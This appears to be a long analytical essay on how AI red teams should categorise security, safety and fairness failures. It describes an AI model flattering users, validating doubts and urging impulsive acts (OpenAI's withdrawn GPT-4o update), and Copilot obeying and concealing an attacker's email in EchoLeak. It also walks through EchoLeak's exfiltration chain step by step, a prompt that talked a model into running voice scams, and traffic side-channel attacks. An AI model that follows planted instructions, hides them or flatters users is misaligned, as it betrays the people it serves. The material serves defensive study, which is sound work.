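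His disagreement with the NIST taxonomy is smaller than it looks. Vassilev and colleagues compare the causes of the two attacks, while he is mainly concerned with how to fix them. They also say that current defences don't offer full protection and that designers may need to assume injections will sometimes succeed. Still, his point matters when naming categories, because if a red team files both attacks under "injection", an engineer may reasonably look for a complete fix that exists for only one of them.

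### What the defences can do

Developers can try to stop a model from obeying hidden text by scanning incoming material for likely attacks, training the model to prioritise the maker's instructions, or marking outside material as data. David C accepts that such methods can make attacks harder. He is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

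He gives no success rates, and any rate measured in a test would need to be interpreted with caution. Vassilev and colleagues point out that evaluations measure a model's vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what an attacker could do with more time, resources or luck. A filter that catches 99 of 100 test messages still lets one through, and an attacker who finds that message can send it to many companies.

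Other defences limit what happens after the model has followed a malicious instruction. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email therefore couldn't search the user's mailbox or send anything. This makes the assistant less useful, since it couldn't look up an old invoice to answer a stranger's question about it, but the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

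Monitoring can also help, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, and failed attempts to use a tool may expose him.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that one must assume a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. They are still fairly optimistic about the long run, and compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a major problem in the early 2000s and that layers of protection have since largely contained. David C fears that prompt injection will get worse first. Many websites were built without protection against SQL injection, and a decade of break-ins followed before programmers adopted better methods. He thinks the same may happen as companies add generative AI to most of their software. Both forecasts could be right, and under either one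 a red team should keep testing for prompt injection after the first fix.

### The old weaknesses remain

Microsoft's video-processing product had a well-known kind of flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider get a company's server to send requests on their behalf. Because the server is inside the company's network, it may reach places that the outsider can't. Microsoft's testers looked for the services that the application used, sent it a specially made video file, and checked its responses for details of internal resources. An outdated FFmpeg component made the attack possible and could have given an attacker greater privileges within the system.

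The developers updated FFmpeg and put it in an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation is useful because somebody will eventually find another flaw in FFmpeg. The same case could have happened in a video service with no AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the case to argue that red teams should test for both old and new weaknesses.

Traffic leaks are a less obvious security failure. A chatbot usually sends its answer a little at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size or arrival time of each data packet. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that an eavesdropper could use the packet sizes to work out the lengths of successive tokens, then use a language model to guess sentences that fit. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the attack worked on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot without exploiting any weakness in the model.

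One possible defence is to send tokens in groups, which hides their individual lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could still identify a conversation's subject. The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 language models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timings alone.

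For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure of how well it found the right conversations while avoiding false alarms. Google's Gemini models scored between 81.9% and 84.0%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71.2% and 77.5%, possibly because the two companies send tokens in larger groups. If only one conversation in 10,000 were about the chosen subject, an eavesdropper could find an estimated 5–20% of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 models.

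In a million conversations, about 100 would be on the subject, and the eavesdropper would identify 5 to 20 of them. That could be more than enough for a government that wanted to arrest a few people for discussing a protest, though it would be a poor result for someone who wanted to find everybody. The estimate comes from tests on one subject, and Microsoft acknowledges that real results would depend on actual traffic. Its announcement also gives the upper figure as 50% instead of 20%.

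McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random text to hide the sizes, grouping tokens, and inserting extra packets. Each helped, but none gave complete protection. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had deployed protections by November 2025. Microsoft says the random padding on its Azure service weakens the attack enough that the company no longer considers it a practical risk. That is consistent with the paper, since a leak can remain without being very useful, but Microsoft is assessing its own fix.

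*Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) collects several papers on related leaks. In one, researchers identified what they were looking for between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on which of four techniques they attacked, even at a setting that makes a model's output more varied. Random guessing would have been right 2% of the time. The researchers could also extract the contents of a confidential data store at more than 25 tokens a second.

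The NIST taxonomy's index of generative attacks has no entry for inferring the subject of a conversation from its network traffic. A red team that relied only on that index could test the model thoroughly and still miss this leak, which could reveal that a user had asked about an illness or a banned newspaper without anyone attacking the model.

### How EchoLeak joined old and new

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could steal information from the assistant by sending one email. Aim Security, the firm that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public register of security flaws.

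Reddy and Gujral (2025) retell the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if meant for the recipient, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot fetched the stranger's email along with the company's confidential material, read them together, and followed the instructions in the email.

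Those instructions told Copilot to put confidential information into a link in its answer. Microsoft had another filter to remove outside links, but it missed one way of writing them. The attacker would still have needed the employee to click the link, so the researchers disguised it as the address of a picture, which the program displaying Copilot's answers loaded automatically.

Microsoft had one more safeguard, which blocked pictures from unfamiliar websites but allowed them from certain Microsoft services. One of these services would fetch an outside address for anyone who sent a correctly formatted request, so the request containing the secret could pass through it to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention the message, so the most suspicious thing the employee would have seen was a broken picture.

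The hidden instructions, and the model's tendency to follow them, were specific to AI. The incomplete link filter, the automatic loading of pictures and the overly permissive Microsoft service were ordinary weaknesses of web software, and the weakness in the Microsoft service closely resembles the request forgery in the video product. Putting a stranger's email next to confidential files was partly an ordinary weakness and partly one specific to AI. A company shouldn't normally give outsiders' material so much access, and a language model makes this mistake far more dangerous because it may follow instructions in that material.

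According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft described the Copilot flaw as "AI command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information. That description covers the new weakness and its impact, but a developer who read only that would not learn about the picture or the trusted service that the attack also relied on. Recording every weakness also gives engineers more than one way to stop the attack. For example, if Copilot's display had not loaded pictures automatically, the attack would have needed a click.

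Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in commercial use. Researchers showed that the attack worked, but Microsoft found no evidence that a criminal had used it. Willison (2025) calls the method an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send information out. An email assistant can hardly avoid the first two, so its developers have most to gain from blocking the ways it can send information out.

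A year later, in June 2026, researchers at the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a similar chain in the same product. The Next Web says it could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files if the user clicked once on a genuine microsoft.com link. TechRadar lists three flaws in the chain: a prompt injection, an error in the timing of how a page was displayed, and a request forgery through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that got past the rules on outside content. Separately, the three could do little harm. Microsoft has repaired this chain too, but attackers still have the opportunity to build another from similar parts.

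### What the public catalogues sort by

Red teams can take some of their security categories from MITRE's ATLAS, which sorts attacks on AI by tactic and technique. ATLAS suits an attack chain like EchoLeak because a team can record each step and compare the sequence with other attacks.

ATLAS is less suitable when there is no attacker. In one of Microsoft's case studies, testers played a distressed user who told a chatbot about his grief, to see how it would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues listed the tactic as "Defense Evasion", although such a user isn't trying to evade anything. In the video case, they took the techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue, because the attack was ordinary. A red team therefore needs both catalogues for security, and something else for accidents.

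The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a ranked list meant to draw developers' attention to the most important risks. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition. Other entries include poisoned data and models, the supply chain, leaked system prompts and uncontrolled use of computing resources, so the list overlaps substantially with the NIST taxonomy. But its entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a method, the disclosure of sensitive information is a result, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model too much power to act, is a design mistake.

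This mixture works for a list of warnings but is awkward for counting. Reddy and Gujral needed five of the ten entries in the 2023 edition to cover the steps of one attack, EchoLeak, and used OWASP's separate list for web applications to describe the more ordinary weaknesses. A company that counted its findings by OWASP entry could record EchoLeak as five problems or as one, depending on who classified it.

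### Is offensive text a security failure?

Suppose an employee jailbreaks his email assistant into writing ethnic slurs, which he reads but sends to nobody. No secret has leaked, nobody's data has changed, and the assistant still works.

This is arguably a security failure because a user has defeated a protection. The NIST taxonomy supports this view, since it counts getting around the owner's restrictions as an attacker's goal, whatever the resulting text contains. A practical argument is that the same jailbreak might later produce a convincing phishing letter, and security engineers may be best able to reproduce and block it.

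On the other hand, the employee hasn't broken the security promise to the customer, and Microsoft's scheme puts hate speech under safety. If every rude answer counted as a security failure, reports of actual data theft could easily be overlooked.

The second argument is better about the impact. The red team should record the jailbreak as a security weakness, so that engineers can look for it in other products, and record the offensive text under safety. The team shouldn't tell the customer that somebody has breached their security.

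Slurs in the assistant's output are a failure of integrity as well as safety if an outsider causes them. Suppose an outsider's hidden text gets the assistant to insert slurs into a reply, and the user sends it to a client without reading it properly. The words may be the same as they would be without an attack, but the outsider has taken control of what the product writes for someone else.

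## Which safety failures must the categories cover?

An engineer who knows the technique behind a jailbreak knows what to repair, but not who could get hurt. Red teams therefore have to categorise safety failures by how people come to harm.

AI products can cause harm in three main ways. They can help a user hurt somebody else, they can hurt the user, or they can be wrong about something a person relies on.

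| Route to harm | Actor | Victim | Evidence a red team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product helps someone hurt others | A hostile user | Usually a third party | The output, and signs that it gives the user more than he could easily get elsewhere |
| The product hurts its own user | An innocent and often vulnerable user | The same person | Whole conversations, judged by people who understand the user's condition |
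| The product is wrong where someone relies on it | An innocent user | The user, or someone the user acts for | The answer, the correct answer, and what a reader would do next |

### Helping someone hurt others

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether a scammer could get a state-of-the-art language model to talk to victims for him. They wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be harmed and described some persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to software that read its answers aloud in a natural voice and turned the other person's speech into text. The resulting system could hold a scam conversation by itself.

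The actor here is the scammer. The published record describes the impact as a "user" falling for the scam and perhaps losing money or having their identity stolen. But this person is a third party who never chose the product and may not know that it exists.

The test showed that the model would accept the task and that readily available software could do the rest. It didn't measure how many people would fall for the scam, and the paper reports no trial on members of the public. To find out, a red team would have to compare the system with a human caller or a recorded message, using volunteers and pretend money.

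Even without such a trial, the transcript of a convincing scam is fairly strong evidence, because scams deceive people mainly through words. For other crimes, someone must still do a good deal of skilled work to turn the text into harm.

### How far is dangerous text from real harm?

Biological weapons are the best-studied example. The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine would. Most such studies tested planning and information retrieval, and few tested whether people could then do the hands-on work.

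*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The target was a virus that biologists routinely use as a tool. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

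The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers, which catch dangerous requests and answers, were switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

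Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, the completion rate was higher in the model group. The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main comparison because they planned the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

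The trial is good evidence against the specific fear that mid-2025 models could turn a large share of novices into competent virologists in two months. Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. Only four of the 77 people in the model group did, or about 5%. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

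It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The result is also weak evidence about other people or other models. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a trained biologist might have noticed and corrected. Two in five of the model group never uploaded a picture, so people with more practice might have got more out of the model. Hong and colleagues point out that more specialised tools have appeared since, and warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial also made the job easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants didn't have to obtain the materials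 or set up a laboratory.

A company's red team shouldn't report that a model explained how to make a weapon as if somebody had made one. It also shouldn't dismiss the finding because novices failed in 2025, since one capable person is enough to make a weapon and the average novice was never the main worry.

Most product teams can't run an eight-week trial, but they can check whether an answer goes beyond what a search would find. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard test for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association. The test's guidance for judges makes a similar distinction. Unless the user shows malicious intent, a chatbot may give generic information that is too indirect to act on, much as a search engine would. It must not supply obscure knowledge that would enable a crime, or assemble public facts into a plan of action.

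Someone has to judge where that line falls. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, another language model can score simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. The team has relied on specialists for these subjects. A tester might be alarmed by a plausible recipe that a chemist might recognise as harmless because it is full of mistakes.

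### Hurting the user

A chatbot can also harm the person it is talking to without revealing dangerous knowledge. Microsoft's testers have played a grieving user, someone seeking advice about mental health and someone who says they intend to hurt themselves. They keep up each role for several turns because one answer may not reveal much.

The team is also working with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidance for such tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe three parts of the guidance. The scenario gives testers the information they need to produce the relevant behaviour. Examples of system behaviour help them tell an acceptable response from a risky one. The user impact describes the possible harms by severity.

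Suppose a user asks the email assistant to write goodbye letters to his children. The scenario should include what else he has told the assistant, since a man about to emigrate might make the same request. If he has said that he can't go on, an acceptable response would ask whether he is safe and direct him to people who can help, and a risky one would simply write the letters. The impact could range from his feeling ignored to his death. A filter for harmful content would probably not flag an affectionate letter.

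Testers who role-play a user in crisis can see how the product behaves, but not what happens to a real person afterwards, because they aren't in crisis themselves and know they are testing a machine. A red team therefore also needs clinicians to judge which behaviour is risky, and reports from users after release.

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, is harder to catch than a bad answer to a crisis because people enjoy it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model's answers were aimed at pleasing users, including by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company's evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before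 its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

That is the company's own finding about how its model behaved, and it doesn't establish that the update injured anybody. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, made a graver allegation. They sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his isolation and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. The company's admission about the update can't settle the family's claim, because Adam died two weeks before the update came out.

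The admission does show that user satisfaction is poor evidence of safety. A red team could test for flattery by presenting the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the assistant calls an angry resignation letter courageous when the user wrote it but rash when a stranger did, it is flattering the user.

### Wrong where someone relies on it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia dealt with a more ordinary failure. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't give the discount after travel, as stated on another page of its website, and refused to refund him.

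The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct information on the other page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, and the decision doesn't identify the technology behind it, so it may well not have been a generative model. But a generative model could make the same mistake and cause the customer the same financial loss.

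The case also had unusually clear evidence, the page with the right answer. A red team can look for the same kind of evidence by comparing an assistant's answers with the documents they should be based on. For the doubled dose, the pharmacist's message gives the correct answer. Testers should repeat the comparison because a model's answers vary.

NIST uses the term "confabulation" for a system confidently presenting false content, including content that departs from the material it was given. Language models naturally confabulate because they predict likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. In NIST's hypothetical example, a system wrongly summarises a patient's records and leads the doctor using it to the wrong diagnosis, so the person harmed is the patient, not the user.

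How someone will use an answer matters as much as whether it is wrong. Somebody will probably correct an assistant that gets the date of an office party wrong, but a user given the wrong deadline for an appeal may find out only after losing the right to appeal.

The second and third routes overlap when loneliness and misinformation occur in the same conversation. One way to separate them is to ask whether correct facts would have prevented the harm. They would have saved Moffatt his money, but they might not help a man who wants goodbye letters, since he may already have his facts right.

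### What three public lists include

A red team can take some of its safety categories from the lists in AILuminate, NIST's generative AI profile and the European Union's code of practice, but each list was written for a different purpose.

AILuminate is a test, so judges must be able to recognise its twelve hazards in an answer. Ghosh and colleagues divide them into physical hazards, such as violent crime; non-physical ones, such as defamation; and contextual ones, which matter only in some products. MLCommons grades each chatbot from Poor to Excellent using a confidential set of prompts, with 1,000 for each hazard.

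NIST's profile has the wider purpose of helping organisations manage risk, so its twelve risks include the environmental impact of running models. It is voluntary and dates from July 2024. NIST still lists it, but says on the page for the parent framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), that version 1.0 "is being revised", so the profile may change too.

The European code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it is voluntary, and its signatories include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the chapter's chairs expected to be about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter names four systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to significantly affect the EU market and spread widely.

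Sorted by route to harm, the entries fall roughly as follows.

| Route | AILuminate | NIST's profile | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone hurt others | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; indiscriminate weapons; hate | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; abusive imagery; information integrity; information security | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
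| Hurts its own user | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content | Human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement | Harmful manipulation, but only on a large scale or of important decision-makers |
| Is wrong where someone relies on it | Specialised advice; defamation | Confabulation | No named risk |
| Other | Privacy; intellectual property | Data privacy; intellectual property; bias; environmental impact; supply chain | Loss of control |

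All three cover the first route well, but they differ in scale. AILuminate includes individual thefts or threats, while the EU code covers attacks that could affect a large part of society.

The categories cover the second route less well. AILuminate tests a single question and answer, so it can detect a chatbot that encourages self-harm outright but not a dependence that develops over weeks. NIST names emotional entanglement as part of human-AI configuration, but its suggested grouping of the twelve risks puts that category under "misuse by humans", which seems unfair to a lonely user who has come to rely on a chatbot that is always kind to him. Signatories to the EU code must consider public mental health when they look for further risks, but one distressed user would not amount to a systemic risk.

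The oddest gap is in the third route, where AILuminate has a category for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice but its judges look for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. A chatbot that recommends twice the safe dose would pass if it added "consult a doctor", while one that gives the right dose without a warning would fail. Judges can't be expected to check thousands of medical answers, but the resulting grade doesn't show whether the advice is right. The whole category is also optional, because it is a contextual hazard. The defamation category comes closer to testing accuracy, because it requires a verifiably false statement, but it covers only statements that damage a living person's reputation.

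AILuminate's prompts leave the same gap. They imitate malicious or vulnerable users who seek a hazardous answer, some of whom know a little about getting round safety rules. None imitates somebody like Moffatt, who asks a sensible question and gets a wrong answer. Ghosh and colleagues also say that their taxonomy wasn't developed for assessing the risk of actual harm. A good grade is therefore useful to a red team only as evidence that a chatbot refuses certain requests.

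The EU code mentions a tendency to "hallucinate", another word for confabulation, as a possible source of systemic risk. But a wrong fare or even a fatal dose would normally be too small to count as a systemic risk. The chapter also focuses on models rather than the products built on them, although signatories should consider the software a model may become part of. A company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model will therefore find little in the chapter to help it deal with wrong summaries.

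NIST may soon separate security from safety more clearly in its guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The second part would cover failures such as the doubled dose. It would still combine misuse with malfunction, which need different responses. A company can suspend a scammer's account, but it has to correct a faulty summary and warn the people who read it.

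A red team for an email assistant could reasonably borrow the names of crimes and weapons from these lists. For harm to users and for errors, it will have to write most of its own entries, starting with what its customers actually ask the product to do. (The lists also treat bias and harmful actions by agents unevenly, and both need fuller treatment than a list of harmful content can give them.)

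### Is harm to an innocent user worse?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same harmful content is "probably worse" when an innocent user triggers it. They don't explain why in detail, but there are at least three good reasons for their view.

Someone who asks for a birthday greeting and gets slurs hasn't consented to read them, unlike an employee who jailbreaks his assistant into writing them. Innocent users also aren't on guard: a patient has no reason to doubt a routine summary, while someone who has tricked a model into giving medical advice has some reason to doubt it. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks in most products, so failures that need no attacker may also happen far more often.

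These reasons work when the person who reads the output is also the person it harms. Suppose instead that a jailbreaker gets a persuasive scam script, connects it to a synthetic voice, and talks a pensioner out of her savings, while a novelist who asks for a scene with a phone scammer gets the same script. The novelist is innocent and has come to no harm. AILuminate's guidance lets characters in a story say things that a chatbot shouldn't say directly to its user. The jailbreak is clearly the worse failure, even though the output is identical.

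The scammer deserves most of the blame for the pensioner's loss, but a red team is trying to prevent harm, and the company could have made the scam harder to carry out. The pensioner didn't consent to anything, and she was no more on her guard than the patient with the wrong dose. The scammer can also use the same script on thousands of other people.

The argument therefore works better as a correction to security habits than as a general rule. Security teams tend to notice a clever jailbreak and overlook a patient, and Bullwinkel and colleagues are right to push against this tendency. But the victim's innocence is what matters, and the victim may never have used the product.

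## When is unfair treatment a threat, and how is it found?

Unfair treatment is a threat whenever a product could treat people worse because of who they are, whether or not anyone intends it. A difference in outcome isn't enough, since an assistant should rank a qualified nurse above an unqualified one for a nursing job. A tester usually has to show that the results depend on the group people belong to, which requires many outputs and some arithmetic. Microsoft's ontology, which has no separate class for fairness, is of little help with this.

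### Three kinds of unfairness

Unequal allocation happens when a product helps to decide who gets something valuable and one group gets less of it without good reason. For example, the email assistant might rank applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. Hiding names may not prevent this. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes the 2018 case of an Amazon model that ranked CVs and learned to mark down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

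A product provides unequal quality of service when it works worse for some people than for others. An assistant might summarise standard English well but misread messages in a dialect, so some users miss deadlines even though everyone pays the same price. When Microsoft (2022) set out to improve its speech-to-text software, it learned to bring in experts early to explain why performance varied. It also had to work out how to collect data respectfully from the communities concerned.

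A product can also treat users unfairly by protecting some less than others. In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries try to extract secrets from simulated apps. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), testers extracted data from one app much faster in Khmer than in English. This is a single comparison, but a Cambodian customer could fairly complain that the product protected him less.

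Demeaning or stereotyped representation concerns how a product portrays people. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) includes a model's answer to a Mandarin request to describe a typical weekend in a Chinese family. In the answer, the father took the children hiking and mended appliances, while the mother cooked dinner and did the housework. Nobody lost a job or got a worse answer, but a product that gives such answers to millions of people may reinforce gender stereotypes.

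These kinds of unfair treatment can overlap, but testers need different evidence for each. To check allocation, a tester compares how often each group gets the job or the loan. To check quality of service, the tester compares how often the product makes mistakes for each group. To check representation, the tester can count how often a group appears in a certain role, but also needs people who know the culture to judge whether the portrayal is insulting.

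### How large is the gap?

The simplest measure is the difference between two rates:

gap in percentage points = (rate for group A − rate for group B) × 100

Suppose the assistant shortlists 60 of 200 applications from people with local-sounding names (30%) and 48 of 200 equally good applications from people with foreign-sounding names (24%). The gap is 6 percentage points, but with so few applications, chance could easily explain it. The 95% interval runs from about 3 points in favour of the foreign-sounding names to 15 points against them.

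The condition "equally good" matters in this example because two reasonable measures of fairness can disagree when groups differ in their qualifications. One compares the groups' shortlisting rates among all applicants, and the other compares them only among applicants who can do the job.

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in group A but only 20 in group B can do the job. A strict assistant shortlists exactly the 70 people who can do the job. A balanced assistant shortlists 35 people from each group, starting with those who can do the job.

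| | Strict assistant | Balanced assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted from group A | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Shortlisted from group B | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Gap among all applicants | 30 points in favour of A | 0 |
| Shortlisted from those in A who can do the job | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Shortlisted from those in B who can do the job | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gap among those who can do the job | 0 | 30 points in favour of B |

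Each assistant fully satisfies one measure of fairness and misses the other by 30 points. No assistant could satisfy both measures with these applicants without rejecting some people who can do the job or shortlisting some who can't.

Many employers would prefer the strict assistant. But whether someone "can do the job" is a judgement, and if it is based on a certificate that group B had little chance to earn, the strict assistant perpetuates an older unfairness. A red team can report both gaps, but someone with the authority to do so must choose which one the product has to keep small.

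### Why one bad output proves little

If a tester gets an assistant to forward private mail to a stranger, even after a hundred failed attempts, the product has a security flaw, because an attacker needs only one success. But if the assistant ranks an applicant called Mehmet below an equally good one called Martin, that single result doesn't show that it treats applicants unfairly. It had to rank one of them second, and it might rank Mehmet first in most other comparisons.

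Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons why a harmful answer is harder to interpret than a security flaw in traditional software, which is usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade. The team may not know how likely the same prompt is to produce another harmful answer. It has little idea why the model produced the first one, or which other prompts would have a similar effect. And people disagree about what counts as harm, so the team needs a detailed policy before it can judge the answer.

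Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts that did not specify gender, including one about a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand.

The paper shows four of the images but gives no counts, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the boss looks like a man in 45 of the 50 images, or 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% range of about 79% to 96%, which is roughly the set of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the testers had made only 10 images and 9 showed a man, the rate would still be 90%, but the range would be wider, from about 60% to 98%.

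Even the interval's low end, 79%, is far above half, so the generator would clearly favour men for this prompt. Whether that is unfair depends on the comparison. If 70% of real bosses in the customer's country were men (another invented number), the generator would exaggerate an existing imbalance. Some people would say it should match the 70%, and others would say it should show men and women equally often. More images would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

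The result would also apply only to this prompt. The generator might respond differently to "manager" than to "boss", so a team making a claim about office scenes in general has to vary the wording as well as repeat each prompt.

A red team can sometimes identify unfair treatment from a single output. If the assistant writes that it marked an applicant down because he is foreign, the team can report the failure immediately. An insult can also hurt the person who reads it, even if the model never repeats it.

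### What tests of hiring have found

Hiring is a good subject for such tests because researchers can change the name on a CV and leave everything else the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method on 14 language models from eight providers in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and created pairs of candidates with the same education and employment history, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White name. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

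The oldest model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023. In 953 of 24,024 pairs, its answer was yes only for the candidate with the White name, and in 443 it was yes only for the one with the Black name. Both candidates got the same answer in the other pairs, so the gap in favour of White names is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 × 100 = 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

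Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the gap. The test considers only the pairs with different answers. If b and c are the two counts of those pairs, the test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c). For GPT-3.5-turbo, the statistic is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. If names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20.

A single example is poor evidence of which group a model favours. Of the 1,396 pairs in which the name changed the answer, 443 (almost a third) went against the overall pattern. A tester who found only one of those pairs would have concluded that the model favoured Black candidates.

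Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the 12 newer models with completed gender tests favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think changes in how companies train models to behave may explain the reversal, and they consider bias in either direction unfair.

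Although the sample is large, only one model represents 2023, so the study is weak evidence about older models in general. The researchers used a single prompt and turned off visible and hidden reasoning where they could. They also had the models judge CVs one at a time, while a commercial product might rank several together. Because of these differences, the study can't replace a test of a company's own product, but it is good evidence that a company can't assume it knows which group its model favours.

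*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large 2025 experiment in which models gave higher scores to names associated with women but lower scores to names associated with Black men. A team that tested race and gender separately could miss a gap that affects one combination of the two. The evidence for India is mixed. One study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

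The wording of a task can also affect whether a model treats people unfairly. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, notes that many models score women higher than men. But it also cites research in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine language of some job advertisements in its judgements of candidates.

The order of the candidates can also affect the result. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and a preference for one position were as important as the demographic effects the researchers wanted to measure. If the assistant tends to choose the first candidate, and Martin always comes before Mehmet, testers will mistake an effect of the order for an effect of the name. They should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

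Courts are starting to deal with claims that AI products treat people unfairly. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells recruitment software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

### What the Singapore exercise found

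Name tests work when the team already knows which groups to compare. In its first Red Teaming Challenge, in late 2024, IMDA wanted to find biases that testers in America or Europe might not think of. Working with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, it brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore. Most were specialists in language, culture or society, not AI.

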